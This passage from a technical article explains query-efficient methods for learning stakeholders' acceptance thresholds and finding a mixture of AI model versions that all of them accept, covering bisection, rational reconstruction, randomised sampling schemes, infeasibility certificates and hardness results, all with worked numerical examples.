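Steps 2 and 3 search $m-1$ edges in total, which is enough because two points determine a line across a triangle and three determine a plane across a tetrahedron. If a stakeholder accepts five of ten versions, 25 edges join a rejected version to an accepted one, but the procedure searches only nine of them. (If no accepted version scores above the bar, all the turning points in step 2 equal 1. The procedure then skips step 3, because the stakeholder accepts only mixtures that give the rejected versions no traffic.)

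The inequality has the form $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_mx_m \ge 1$, and the procedure sets $c_r = 0$. The left-hand side must equal 1 at every turning point, which determines the other coefficients. On the edge between $r$ and an accepted version $j$, this requires $c_j\alpha_{rj} = 1$. On the edge between another rejected version $k$ and $a$, it requires $c_a\alpha_{ka} + c_k(1-\alpha_{ka}) = 1$. Therefore

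$$c_j = \frac{1}{\alpha_{rj}}, \qquad c_k = \frac{1 - \alpha_{ka}c_a}{1-\alpha_{ka}}.$$

Stakeholder 2 in the three-version example scores the versions 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 and has a bar of 0.7. The developer knows none of these numbers. The first three questions show that the stakeholder accepts version 2 and rejects versions 1 and 3, so the developer takes version 1 as $r$ and version 2 as $a$. The search between versions 1 and 2 gives a turning point of 0.625, so $c_2 = 1/0.625 = 1.6$. The search between versions 3 and 2 gives 0.4, so $c_3 = (1 - 0.4 \times 1.6)/0.6 = 0.6$. The stakeholder accepts a mixture exactly when

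$$1.6x_2 + 0.6x_3 \ge 1.$$

For equal shares the left-hand side is 0.733, so this inequality is a cut for the refused mixture. It also describes the stakeholder's whole acceptance region, which is more than a cut needs to do, so the developer never has to question this stakeholder again.

### From an interval to an exact fraction

Bisection alone would give only an interval around each turning point. The table shows the search between versions 3 and 2, with values rounded to four decimal places. The developer sees the answers but not the scores.

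| Question | Share of version 2 | Score (hidden) | Answer | Turning point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Accept | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Reject | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | Reject | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.7188 | Accept | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | 0.7031 | Accept | 0.375 and 0.4063 |
| 6 | 0.3906 | 0.6953 | Reject | 0.3906 and 0.4063 |
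| 7 | 0.3984 | 0.6992 | Reject | 0.3984 and 0.4063 |
| 8 | 0.4023 | 0.7012 | Accept | 0.3984 and 0.4023 |

Repeated halving never lands on 0.4, but the developer can still recover it exactly because the scores and the bar lie on a grid with step size $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In grid steps, the bar is 7 and the two scores are 5 and 10, so the turning point is $(7-5)/(10-5) = 2/5$. With any such grid, every turning point is a fraction of whole numbers with a denominator of at most $1/\varepsilon$, which is 10 here.

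Over a common denominator, the difference between two different fractions of this kind is a whole number of at least 1 divided by the product of their denominators. For example, 2/5 and 3/7 differ by 1/35. The product is at most $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the fractions are at least $\varepsilon^2$ apart, or 0.01 here. An interval of width $\varepsilon^2/2$ can therefore contain only one candidate, so Choo and colleagues continue the bisection until the interval is no wider than that, or 0.005 here. Eight halvings reduce the width to 0.0039.

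The developer then finds the fraction without asking more questions, a step known as rational reconstruction. For each denominator in turn, the developer takes the smallest fraction at or above the lower end of the interval and checks whether it is also at or below the upper end. Here the candidates are 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 2/5, and only 2/5 fits.

The search between versions 1 and 2 also takes eight questions. With the three questions about single versions, stakeholder 2 answers $3 + 2 \times 8 = 19$ questions. The search could use fewer questions, because only 32 fractions above 0 and up to 1 have a denominator of at most 10. Five well-chosen questions can identify any one of them, which would reduce the total to 13. At any precision, though, this method saves only two or three questions per turning point.

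The seventh question in the table compares a score of 0.6992 with a bar of 0.7, so the reviewer must notice a shortfall of less than 0.001 even though the grid has steps of 0.1. An automated test that works from known scores can do that, but a human reviewer could easily answer wrongly. One wrong answer makes the rest of the bisection search the wrong half.

### How the cost grows

In general, LearnHyperplane takes at most

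$$m + (m-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

questions, which grows in proportion to $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Teh and Goldberg use the procedure in simulations with ten versions and a grid of 1/32, where it needs 109 questions. With ten versions, a precision of 0.01 takes 145 questions and a precision of 0.001 takes 199. A tenfold finer grid therefore adds 54 questions in this case, while an eleventh version at a precision of 0.01 adds 16.

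LearnHyperplane has to run only once per stakeholder, and its result is exact. The general method needs the same order of questions, up to logarithmic factors, for every cut. But LearnHyperplane requires the average-score rule and correct answers even at the boundary, where the general method tolerates some errors.

The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of versions, even when there is only one stakeholder. Choo and colleagues consider a stakeholder with a bar of 1, who gives one version a score of 1 and all the others 0. This stakeholder accepts that version on its own but refuses every mixture, even one that sends that version 99% of the traffic. Another possible stakeholder scores every version 0 and refuses everything. The developer can tell the two apart only by asking about the version the first stakeholder accepts, on its own, so it must ask about all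 $m$ versions before concluding that nothing is acceptable, and choosing the questions at random does not help.

If only one stakeholder mattered, those $m$ questions would also be enough, since the developer could deploy any accepted version. The developer needs the boundary because other stakeholders must accept the same mixture, and learning the boundary takes more questions. Teh and Goldberg show that the number of possible boundaries grows as $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power proportional to $m$. Each answer is yes or no, so any deterministic method for three or more versions needs on the order of $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions to tell these boundaries apart. The number of questions LearnHyperplane asks is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible for this task.

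### Why scores and bars must lie on a grid

Bisection runs forever when one stakeholder wants version 1 to handle at least 60% of requests and another wants it to handle at most 60%. Choo and colleagues prove that no method can solve all problems of this kind, where the 60% can be any share $t$ between 0 and 1. The first stakeholder scores version 1 at 1 and version 2 at 0, with a bar of $t$. The second scores version 1 at 0 and version 2 at 1, with a bar of $1-t$. The only mixture both accept gives version 1 a share of exactly $t$.

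A method that always stops does so after receiving a finite list of yes/no answers. All such lists can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the method has at most a countable number of possible outputs. A countable set of numbers has total length zero, so the method gives a wrong result for almost every $t$ between 0 and 1. A method that makes random choices but must always be correct fails for the same reason, since fixing its random choices in advance makes it deterministic.

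Some stakeholders do have scores on a grid. If a reviewer runs a fixed test of 1,000 items and requires a certain number of passes, each version's score and the bar are multiples of 0.001. For other cases, Choo and colleagues suggest treating the grid as a limit on how precisely stakeholders apply their standards. Suppose a stakeholder judges by rounded numbers, each within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The stakeholder will accept any mixture that truly clears the bar by at least $2\varepsilon$, and any mixture they accept truly falls short by at most $2\varepsilon$. The possible shortfall is only 0.002 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, but it is 0.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which is far larger than the slack of 0.02 to 0.04 in the three-version example.

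The developer could also assume the wrong grid, which is a different problem from the stakeholder rounding. Suppose stakeholder 2's bar were 0.71, while the developer still assumed steps of 0.1. The turning point between versions 3 and 2 would be 0.42, and the eight questions would narrow it to the interval from 0.4180 to 0.4219. No fraction with a denominator of at most 10 lies in that interval, so the developer would discover the mistake and could continue the bisection with a finer grid. But a bar of 0.7005 would produce exactly the answers in the table. The developer would record a turning point of 0.4 instead of 0.401, with no way of noticing the error. The learned region would then include some mixtures that the stakeholder narrowly rejects, so it is safer to assume a grid that is too fine than too coarse.

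### What the answers leave undetermined

The inequality for stakeholder 2 looks different from the original rule, $0.2x_1 + 1.0x_2 + 0.5x_3 \ge 0.7$, but it is the same rule on another scale. Subtracting 0.2 from every score and from the bar gives scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.3 and a bar of 0.5. Dividing everything by 0.5 gives scores of 0, 1.6 and 0.6 and a bar of 1. Choo and colleagues show that this always happens when some accepted version scores above the bar, with

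$$c_j = \frac{u_j - u_r}{\tau - u_r}.$$

The developer learns these ratios but not $u_r$, the score of the rejected version used as a reference, or $\tau - u_r$, the distance from that score to the bar. More questions would not help, because all values of these two numbers that fit the ratios give the same answers to every question.

Knowing that the grid has steps of 0.1 and that scores lie between 0 and 1 leaves only three sets of numbers that fit stakeholder 2's answers. The scores can be 0, 0.8 and 0.3 with a bar of 0.5, or all four numbers can be higher by 0.1 or by 0.2. Stakeholder 1's answers fit 25 sets, which give different values for the slack. For the mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), the true slack is 0.04, but the answers fit 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.05 equally well. The developer can therefore tell that the mixture passes, but not by how much on the stakeholder's own scale.

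The developer can still learn a good deal from the ratios about a stakeholder who wants to keep its criteria private. From 19 answers, it learns that stakeholder 2 places version 3 three eighths of the way from version 1 to version 2. If the developer has also measured the relevant rates, it may be able to work out the stakeholder's bar. In the chatbot example, the safety team's turning point is a 62.5% share for the strict version. If the developer knows that the strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and the other version to 1%, it can calculate that the team's limit is 0.5%, provided the team judges by the same rates.

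## Searching for a mixture that all stakeholders accept

With several stakeholders, the simplest approach is to run LearnHyperplane on each of them. The developer then has one inequality per stakeholder, and a linear program either finds a mixture that satisfies them all or shows that there is none. With five versions and a precision of 0.01, each boundary takes at most $5 + 4 \times 15 = 65$ questions, so ten stakeholders take at most 650 questions and 10,000 stakeholders at most 650,000. For $n$ stakeholders, $m$ versions and precision $\varepsilon$, the number of questions grows as $nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Teh and Goldberg's lower bound for learning one boundary extends to learning all $n$, so no method that learns every boundary can improve on this baseline by more than a constant factor.

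A search that asks fewer questions therefore has to leave some boundaries unlearned, which is often possible because many conditions do not affect the result. In the chatbot example, a second hospital that tolerated 10% refusals would accept every mixture that the first hospital accepts, so the developer would not need to know the second hospital's exact limit.

### Learning a boundary only after a refusal

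Choo and colleagues give a deterministic method that learns a stakeholder's boundary only when that stakeholder refuses a proposal. It repeats three steps:

1. Find a mixture that satisfies every condition learned so far. If there are several, take the one with the largest share of version 1, and break ties by the share of version 2, then version 3, and so on. If there is none, stop and report that no mixture is acceptable to everyone.
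2. Propose this mixture, one at a time, to the stakeholders whose boundaries are still unknown. If they all accept, stop and output it.
3. As soon as one refuses, run LearnHyperplane on that stakeholder and return to step 1. If the stakeholder turns out to reject every version, stop, because no mixture can be acceptable.

If the method outputs a mixture, the stakeholders with unknown boundaries have just accepted it, and it satisfies the exact conditions of all the others. If the method stops without finding one, the conditions it has learned rule out every mixture. The search must end because a stakeholder whose boundary is known never refuses again, so $n$ stakeholders can cause at most $n$ refusals. In the hard case from Bei and colleagues, 21 stakeholders could force 4,003 proposals, but here they can cause at most 21 refusals.

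The table shows the method at work on the three-version example, where each boundary takes 19 questions.

| Round | Proposed mixture | Answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | Stakeholder 1 accepts, stakeholder 2 refuses | 2, then 19 to learn stakeholder 2's boundary |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.625, 0) | Stakeholder 1 accepts, stakeholder 3 refuses | 2, then 19 to learn stakeholder 3's boundary |
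| 3 | (0.297, 0.578, 0.125) | Stakeholder 1 accepts | 1 |

The first proposal gives version 1 all the traffic because the developer has no conditions yet. Stakeholder 2's condition turns out to be $1.6x_2 + 0.6x_3 \ge 1$. Version 2 counts for more than version 3 in this condition, so giving version 2 a share of $1/1.6 = 62.5\%$ meets it with the least traffic. Stakeholder 3 then requires at least 12.5% for version 3. That share contributes 0.075 to stakeholder 2's condition, so version 2 needs a share of $0.925/1.6 \approx 57.8\%$ to contribute the rest. Version 1 gets the remaining 29.7%.

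The search takes 43 questions, compared with 57 for learning all three boundaries, and never learns stakeholder 1's boundary. It also finds the acceptable mixture with the largest share of version 1, because the last proposal has the largest share that the learned conditions allow, and the unlearned conditions could only reduce it. A developer who wants to use one version as much as possible, perhaps because it is the cheapest to run, can therefore number it 1.

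The drawback is that the search raises version 1's share until other stakeholders' conditions allow no more. Stakeholders 2 and 3 end exactly at their bars, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, so a small error could make either one refuse. With the baseline's 14 extra questions, the developer could instead choose a mixture from the middle of the acceptable region, such as (0.218, 0.622, 0.160), where every stakeholder's score is more than 0.02 above the bar.

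### How many checks the deterministic method can need

In the worst case, every stakeholder eventually refuses a proposal, and the one who refuses is always the last one asked. The checks then add up to $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$, and the developer still has to learn every boundary. The total number of questions grows as $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is worse than the baseline. The extra checks hardly matter for a small group. With five versions and a precision of 0.01, they can outnumber the questions used to learn boundaries only if there are at least 130 stakeholders. With 10,000 stakeholders, there could be about 50 million checks.

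In practice, the number of questions depends on how many stakeholders refuse before their boundaries are known. If only ten of the 10,000 do, the developer goes through the list at most 11 times, making up to 110,000 checks, and asks another 650 questions to find the boundaries. The method needs fewer checks and questions in total than the baseline as long as no more than 63 stakeholders refuse.

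The developer can also limit the number of refusals by proposing the centre of gravity of the remaining region, as in a cutting-plane method. The search stays correct because the correctness argument requires only that each proposal satisfy the learned conditions. If some mixture exceeds every stakeholder's bar by at least 0.01, the volume argument then limits a five-version search to 40 refusals, however many stakeholders there are. With 10,000 stakeholders, the search takes at most about 413,000 questions. If no mixture has that much slack, the search still ends with the correct result but may take longer.

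### Random samples and doubled weights

Choo and colleagues also give a randomised method that avoids the $n^2$ term. It adapts Kenneth Clarkson's technique for linear programs with few variables and many conditions. As *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) describes it, Clarkson's method solves the problem for a small random sample of the conditions and checks which of the others the solution breaks. It then makes those conditions more likely to enter the next sample.

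Brise and Gärtner (2009), in *Clarkson's Algorithm for Violator Spaces*, picture the sampling as drawing slips from a voting box. In the developer's problem, the box starts with one slip per stakeholder, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw $16(m-1)^2$ slips at random, or all of them if there are fewer. With five versions, this means 256 slips.
2. Learn the boundary of every stakeholder drawn, unless it is already known.
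3. Find the mixture with the largest share of version 1 that satisfies the stakeholders drawn, breaking ties as before. If there is none, stop and report that no mixture is acceptable to everyone.
4. Propose this mixture to all $n$ stakeholders. If they all accept, stop and output it. Otherwise, return the slips to the box, double the number of slips for every objector, and start the next round.

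The result is always correct because the method outputs a mixture only after every stakeholder has accepted it, and reports failure only when the drawn stakeholders' conditions rule out every mixture.

Even the first sample usually leaves few objectors. Suppose the developer draws 257 of the 10,000 stakeholders and sets the last one aside. In any group of 257, at most five people would each object to the mixture chosen for the other 256. The person set aside is equally likely to be any of the 257, so the chance that they object is at most 5/257, or about 1.9%. The same limit applies to everyone outside the sample of 256, so on average at most about 190 stakeholders object in the first round.

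The limit of five comes from geometry. With $m$ versions, a small group of stakeholders, whom Choo and colleagues call witnesses, is enough to determine the outcome:

- If no mixture is acceptable to everyone, there are at most $m$ witnesses, whose acceptance regions already have no mixture in common.
- If an acceptable mixture exists, there are at most $m-1$ witnesses, whose conditions alone lead to the final mixture. In the three-version example, they are stakeholders 2 and 3.

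At least one witness must object in every failed round. If no mixture is acceptable to every stakeholder, then every mixture is unacceptable to at least one witness. If there is an acceptable mixture, let $x^*$ be the final one, and suppose that all the witnesses accept the proposal $y$ from a failed round. The developer's rule ranks $x^*$ first among the mixtures that satisfy the witnesses, so $y$ cannot rank above it. The rule also ranks $y$ first among the mixtures that satisfy every stakeholder in the sample, and $x^*$ is one of these, so $x^*$ cannot rank above $y$. The two must therefore be the same mixture. Everyone accepts $x^*$, so the round could not have failed.

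Each failed round therefore doubles the slips of at least one witness. With five witnesses, this increases their slips by an average of about 15% per round, in the sense of compound growth, while the total number of slips grows by only about 2% per round on average. The witnesses cannot have more slips than there are in the box, so the failed rounds must come to an end. Choo and colleagues turn this argument into a limit on the expected number of rounds,

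$$1 + \frac{b \ln n}{\ln 2 - 1/4} \;\approx\; 1 + 2.26\, b \ln n,$$

where $b$ is the number of witnesses. The expected number of questions then grows at most as

$$nm\log n + \min\{n,\; m^3\log n\}\cdot m\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The first term covers the checks and the second covers learning boundaries.

### When sampling is worth the extra checks

The second term is smaller than the baseline's $nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when $n$ is much larger than $m^3\log n$, because the developer then learns only a small fraction of the boundaries. But the first term is smaller than the baseline only when $\log n$ is smaller than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, up to constant factors, so the bound shows a saving only when there are many stakeholders and the precision is finer than roughly $1/n$.

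With five versions, 10,000 stakeholders and a precision of 0.01, the bound allows about 105 rounds of 10,000 checks, or more than a million questions. It also allows 256 new boundaries per round, enough to cover all 10,000 stakeholders and add another 650,000 questions. With a million stakeholders, the developer would learn at most about 40,000 boundaries on average, or 4% of the total, but the bound on the checks would be 157 million, compared with 65 million questions for learning everyone's boundary.

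Sampling looks less attractive here than in its original setting because each check requires asking a stakeholder, and so counts as a question like any other. In an ordinary linear program, the conditions are known, and testing a solution against one of them takes a line of arithmetic.

Brise and Gärtner also analyse another of Clarkson's sampling schemes, which needs far fewer checks. The developer draws one random sample at the start, learns the boundaries of everyone in it, and proposes a mixture to all the stakeholders. The developer then learns the boundary of every objector and keeps all the known conditions for the next proposal, instead of drawing a new sample. Stakeholders whose boundaries are known can't object, so each failed round adds at least one new witness to this group. After at most $m$ failed rounds, the group contains all the witnesses and the search ends.

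If the first sample has about $m\sqrt{n/2}$ stakeholders, Brise and Gärtner's result implies that the group grows to at most $2(m+1)\sqrt{n/2}$ on average. With five versions and 10,000 stakeholders, the developer starts with about 350 boundaries and ends with at most about 850 on average. Five rounds of checks add 50,000 questions, so the expected total is at most about 105,000, less than a sixth of the baseline.

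The table compares the upper limits for five versions, 10,000 stakeholders and a precision of 0.01. The limits in the last two rows apply to the average over the random draws, and the others hold for every run.

| Method | Boundaries learned | Checks | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn everyone | 10,000 | None | 650,000 |
| Learn one objector per round, favouring version 1 | 10,000 | 50 million | 50.7 million |
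| Learn one objector per round, proposing the centre (if a slack of 0.01 is possible) | 40 | 410,000 | 413,000 |
| Draw a new sample each round and double objectors' slips | 10,000 | 1.05 million | 1.7 million |
| Draw one sample and add every objector | 850 | 50,000 | 105,000 |

Actual searches may take far fewer questions than these limits. A round of the doubling method takes at most 10,000 checks and $256 \times 65 = 16{,}640$ questions about new boundaries, so the method beats the baseline if it finishes within 24 rounds. The number of rounds depends on how soon the witnesses enter the sample. With 256 draws from about 10,000 slips, the developer can expect to draw one of a witness's slips once there are about 40 of them, which takes five or six doublings. If the witnesses all object at the same time, the search might take about six rounds, but if five witnesses object in turn, it might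 take closer to 30. These estimates are rough, and Choo and colleagues do not report any experiments that would test them.

### The fewest questions that could be enough

Any method that is always correct must ask every stakeholder at least one question before it outputs a mixture. Suppose it outputs a mixture without asking stakeholder 7. If stakeholder 7 were replaced by someone who rejects everything, the method would receive the same answers and output the same mixture, which would now be wrong. With 10,000 stakeholders, the developer needs at least 10,000 questions to confirm that a mixture is acceptable to all of them. Showing that no acceptable mixture exists can take far fewer, because the developer can stop after finding two stakeholders with incompatible demands.

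The developer has to ask every stakeholder only because all of them must accept the mixture. Teh and Goldberg show that if the developer can tolerate some objections, a random sample can be enough, and its size need not grow with the number of stakeholders.

The required precision also raises the minimum number of answers. Choo and colleagues return to the cases where the demanded minimum shares add up to exactly 100%. The first $m$ stakeholders make these demands and all the others accept everything, but the developer does not know this. With five versions and a precision of 0.01, there are 3,764,376 possible sets of demands, and telling them apart takes at least 22 answers from the first five stakeholders in the worst case. Each of the other 9,995 stakeholders must answer at least once, which brings the minimum to 10,017 answers.

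Random choices cannot reduce this by much. If all the possible sets of demands are equally likely, any method needs an average of at least 21.8 answers from the first five stakeholders to identify the right one. In general, when there are at least as many stakeholders as versions, the lower bound grows as

$$(n - m) + (m-1)\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The number of stakeholders and the precision therefore appear as separate terms, whereas the baseline multiplies them. In the five-version case, the single-sample scheme needs 105,000 questions, which is still about ten times the lower bound. About half of these questions come from checking the same stakeholders several times. Choo and colleagues also identify repeated checks as the main source of the gap between their own methods and the lower bound.

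### Predicting who will object

A developer may know from past reviews which stakeholders tend to be strict, and asking them first can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose there are two versions, and 50 stakeholders each cap version 1's share of the traffic, with caps running from 99% down to 50% in steps of one percentage point. Finding each boundary to a precision of 0.01 takes 17 questions. If the developer uses the deterministic method and starts with the most lenient stakeholder, each new proposal satisfies the limits learned so far but breaks the next one. The developer then has to learn all 50 boundaries, which takes 900 questions. If the developer starts with the strictest stakeholder instead, the first refusal lets them find the 50% limit and propose that share for version 1. The other 49 stakeholders accept it, and the search takes 67 questions in total.

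Choo and colleagues measure the quality of a predicted order by $R$, the number of stakeholders whose boundaries the developer has to learn when asking in that order. The number of questions grows at most as $(n + m\log(1/\varepsilon))R$. In the example above, $R$ is 50 for the first order and 1 for the second. A bad prediction cannot make the result wrong, and $R$ cannot exceed $n$, so the usual worst-case limit still holds.

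This bound assumes a full pass through the stakeholders in every round, although a round ends at the first refusal. If 10 of the 10,000 stakeholders refuse, and all 10 are among the first 100 in the order, the failed rounds take at most 1,000 checks. Learning ten boundaries takes another 650 questions, and the final pass takes at most 10,000. The total of 11,650 is close to the lower bound of 10,017, so a good prediction could save more questions than any of the sampling schemes.

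Predictions help the doubling method less. The developer can start by giving more slips to stakeholders near the top of the list: $n$ to the first, $n/2$ to the second, $n/3$ to the third and so on, rounded up. If all five witnesses are among the first 100 of 10,000 stakeholders, the limit on the expected number of rounds falls from 105 to 80. Even if they are the first five, the limit falls only to 46. If one of them is last, the limit rises to 132.

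Even with a prediction, the developer has to ask every stakeholder. The method must give the correct result when the prediction is wrong, and the developer can only check the prediction by asking.

### Predicting a good mixture

The developer may instead have a promising mixture, perhaps from a previous release or from its own tests. Proposing it to everyone takes $n$ questions, and if they all accept, the search ends after the fewest possible questions. In the three-version example, a developer who guessed (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) would need three questions instead of 43.

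The number of stakeholders who reject a mixture doesn't reliably show how much more searching is needed. Choo and colleagues point out that many of those who accepted may be very close to their thresholds, so a slight change to satisfy one objector could make many of them refuse.

A predicted mixture can also speed up LearnHyperplane. Bisection normally starts in the middle of each edge, but the developer can instead start from the ratio of the two versions in the predicted mixture. The developer moves from there in steps that double in size until the answer changes, then bisects the last step. If the prediction is off by $\delta$, the search takes on the order of $1 + \log(1 + \delta/\varepsilon^2)$ questions per turning point, and Choo and colleagues prove that the logarithmic dependence on $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable.

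Predicting a turning point reduces the number of questions only if the prediction is very accurate. At a precision of 0.01, ordinary bisection takes 15 questions per turning point. Starting from a perfect prediction takes two or three, but the first step is only 0.00005 wide, so a prediction that is off by even one percentage point takes more questions than bisection.

A mixture that everyone accepts may also give poor starting points. In (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), version 2 has 71% of the combined traffic of versions 1 and 2, and 80% of the combined traffic of versions 2 and 3. Stakeholder 2's turning points on those edges are 62.5% and 40%. The mixture whose ratios match both turning points is about (0.19, 0.32, 0.48), which stakeholder 2 refuses. Other stakeholders have different turning points, so a starting mixture that is ideal for one may be of little use for another.

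## When no mixture satisfies everyone

Suppose a regulator joins the safety team and the hospital in the chatbot example and caps harmful replies at 0.3%. If the strict version handles a share $p$ of conversations, the mixture's rate of harmful replies is $1 - 0.8p$ percent, so the regulator accepts only if $p$ is at least 87.5%. The hospital still accepts only if $p$ is at most 70%. As Teh and Goldberg point out, no mixture satisfies both, yet the developer has to run something. Keeping the current system does not avoid the choice, because that system is one of the available versions.

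### Proving that no mixture exists

With two versions, the developer can see the conflict on a line. With more than two, the developer needs a different kind of proof, which can use a weighted sum of the requirements. Suppose each percentage point of harmful replies counts as much as 12.5 points of refusals. The strict version then totals $12.5 \times 0.2 + 12 = 14.5$, and the lenient version totals $12.5 \times 1 + 2 = 14.5$, so every mixture of the two also totals 14.5. A mixture within both limits would total at most $12.5 \times 0.3 + 9 = 12.75$, so no such mixture exists.

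A weighting of this kind exists whenever no mixture is acceptable to everyone. Mathematicians call such a result a theorem of the alternative, because exactly one of two statements must be true. In terms of scores and bars, the statements are:

- Some mixture reaches every stakeholder's bar.
- Some weighting of the stakeholders leaves every version below the weighted bar. That is, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, none negative and all together summing to one, such that for every version $j$

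$$w_1u_{1j} + w_2u_{2j} + \dots + w_nu_{nj} \;<\; w_1\tau_1 + w_2\tau_2 + \dots + w_n\tau_n .$$

If every version's weighted score is below the weighted bar, every mixture's is too, because a mixture's weighted score is an average of its versions' weighted scores. But a mixture that reached every bar would have a weighted score at least as high as the weighted bar, so no mixture can reach every bar in this case.

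We can see why one of them must be true by representing each mixture as a point in $n$ dimensions, whose coordinates are the amounts by which the stakeholders' scores exceed or miss their bars. These points form a convex set. A mixture satisfies everyone when its point has no negative coordinate. If the set contains no such point, a flat surface separates it from the region where no coordinate is negative, and the surface's coefficients give the weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the region extends without limit in every positive direction.

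The developer can compute the weights with a linear program from the boundaries it has already learned. Because those boundaries are exact, the proof also works when a mixture comes close to satisfying everyone but fails, a case the volume test for emptiness cannot settle.

### Which stakeholders conflict

In the chatbot example, no mixture satisfies both the regulator and the hospital, so these two form the witness set. The safety team, whose limit of 0.5% is looser than the regulator's, is not part of the proof.

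The limit of $m$ witnesses follows from Helly's theorem, published in 1923. If finitely many convex sets in $d$ dimensions have no common point, then some group of at most $d+1$ of them also has no common point. Mixtures of $m$ versions form a simplex of dimension $m-1$, so $d+1 = m$.

Sometimes the full number is necessary. Take the example with three versions and three stakeholders, and raise every bar by 0.1, to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. Each pair of stakeholders can still agree:

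- Stakeholders 1 and 2 both accept (0.25, 0.75, 0).
- Stakeholders 2 and 3 both accept (0, 0.75, 0.25).
- Stakeholders 1 and 3 both accept (0.75, 0, 0.25).

No mixture satisfies all three, so a developer who only compared stakeholders two at a time would miss the conflict.

The developer can find the witnesses without asking further questions, as Choo and colleagues note. They start with all the boundaries found in the search and remove one stakeholder at a time, putting that stakeholder back only if the rest have a mixture in common. The stakeholders who remain at the end have no mixture in common, but would if any one of them were removed. By Helly's theorem, there are at most $m$ of them.

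Knowing the witnesses shows the developer whom to talk to, because at least one of them has to relax a bar unless the menu changes. In the chatbot example, either the hospital would have to accept 10.75% refusals or the regulator would have to accept 0.44% harmful replies. In a larger group, persuading one witness may not be enough, because other stakeholders may be in conflict too.

### What a new version would have to achieve

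The developer can also change the menu, and the weights give a minimum target for a new version. The table shows the weights for the three-version example with the raised bars.

| | Weight | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.432 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.216 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.351 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
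| Weighted total | | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.616 |

Every version scores 0.546 against a weighted bar of 0.616. Adding a fourth version can make an acceptable mixture possible only if it scores at least 0.616 on these weights. Otherwise, the same weights would prove that no mixture of the four is acceptable.

Reaching the target may not be enough. Suppose version 4 scores 1 with stakeholders 1 and 3 but 0 with stakeholder 2. Its weighted total is 0.784, well above the target. But for stakeholders 1 and 2, version 4 is no better than version 1, so the only mixture they both accept is still 25% version 1 and 75% version 2. Stakeholder 3 refuses that mixture, so the conflict remains, and one could prove it with a different set of weights.

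A more balanced version would work. If version 4 scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its weighted total is only 0.689, and stakeholder 3 rejects it when it is used alone. But sending 80% of requests to version 4 and 20% to version 3 gives scores of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.44, which all three stakeholders accept.

The weights convert between the stakeholders' private scales and do not measure how much each stakeholder matters. If stakeholder 1 doubled all its scores and its bar, halving its weight would give the same proof. The developer can therefore use the learned conditions, such as $1.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 \ge 1$ for stakeholder 1, in place of the hidden scores. With these conditions, the weights are 0.519, 0.312 and 0.169, and every version has a weighted score of 0.831, below the bar of 1. To place a new version on the same scale, the developer needs one more turning point from each stakeholder. At a precision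 of 0.1, that takes nine questions per stakeholder, or 27 in all.

### Deploying the mixture with the fewest refusals

Building a new version takes time, and the developer has to deploy something in the meantime. One option is the mixture that the fewest stakeholders refuse. In the chatbot example, the minimum is one refusal. Only the regulator refuses if the strict version's share is between 62.5% and 70%, and only the hospital refuses if it is 87.5% or more. The developer can't choose between these two outcomes by counting refusals.

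Mixing can still reduce the number of refusals when unanimity is impossible. Teh and Goldberg give an example with four versions and four stakeholders. Three stakeholders each want a different pair of versions 1, 2 and 3 to handle a combined share of at least 60% of requests, and the fourth wants version 4 to handle at least 30%. Adding the first three demands shows that versions 1 to 3 would need at least 90% of requests, which leaves at most 10% for version 4. Only the fourth stakeholder refuses an even split among versions 1 to 3, while at least two refuse any single version.

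Once the boundaries are known, an ordinary linear program can find a mixture that everyone accepts, if one exists, but minimising refusals can still be hard. Choo and colleagues proved that finding the mixture with the most acceptances is NP-hard, even if every score is 0 or 1, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve many other problems believed to be intractable. Teh and Goldberg proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee coming arbitrarily close to the minimum number of refusals. Their result does not rule out a method that always stays within some fixed multiple of that minimum.

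The proof translates a known hard problem into a set of stakeholders. The problem is to choose as few junctions as possible in a network so that every link has a chosen junction at one or both ends. For a network with 20 junctions, the menu has one version per junction and one spare. Each junction has a stakeholder who wants its version to get at least 5%. Each link has 400 identical stakeholders who want the versions at its two ends to total at most 5%.

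Having a block of 400 stakeholders refuse is worse than having all 20 junction stakeholders refuse, so the best mixture satisfies every block. Two linked junctions then cannot both have 5%, so at least one of their stakeholders refuses. Every link therefore has a refusing stakeholder on at least one end, and minimising refusals is the same as choosing the fewest junctions that touch every link.

This construction needs many versions. With only a few, the developer can find the exact minimum by checking every point where $m-1$ boundaries cross, counting the sides of the simplex as boundaries, because at least one best mixture is at such a point. Three versions and 500 stakeholders give at most 126,253 points, which a computer can check quickly. Five versions and 10,000 stakeholders give at most about 417 trillion, so having few versions does not by itself make this method practical.

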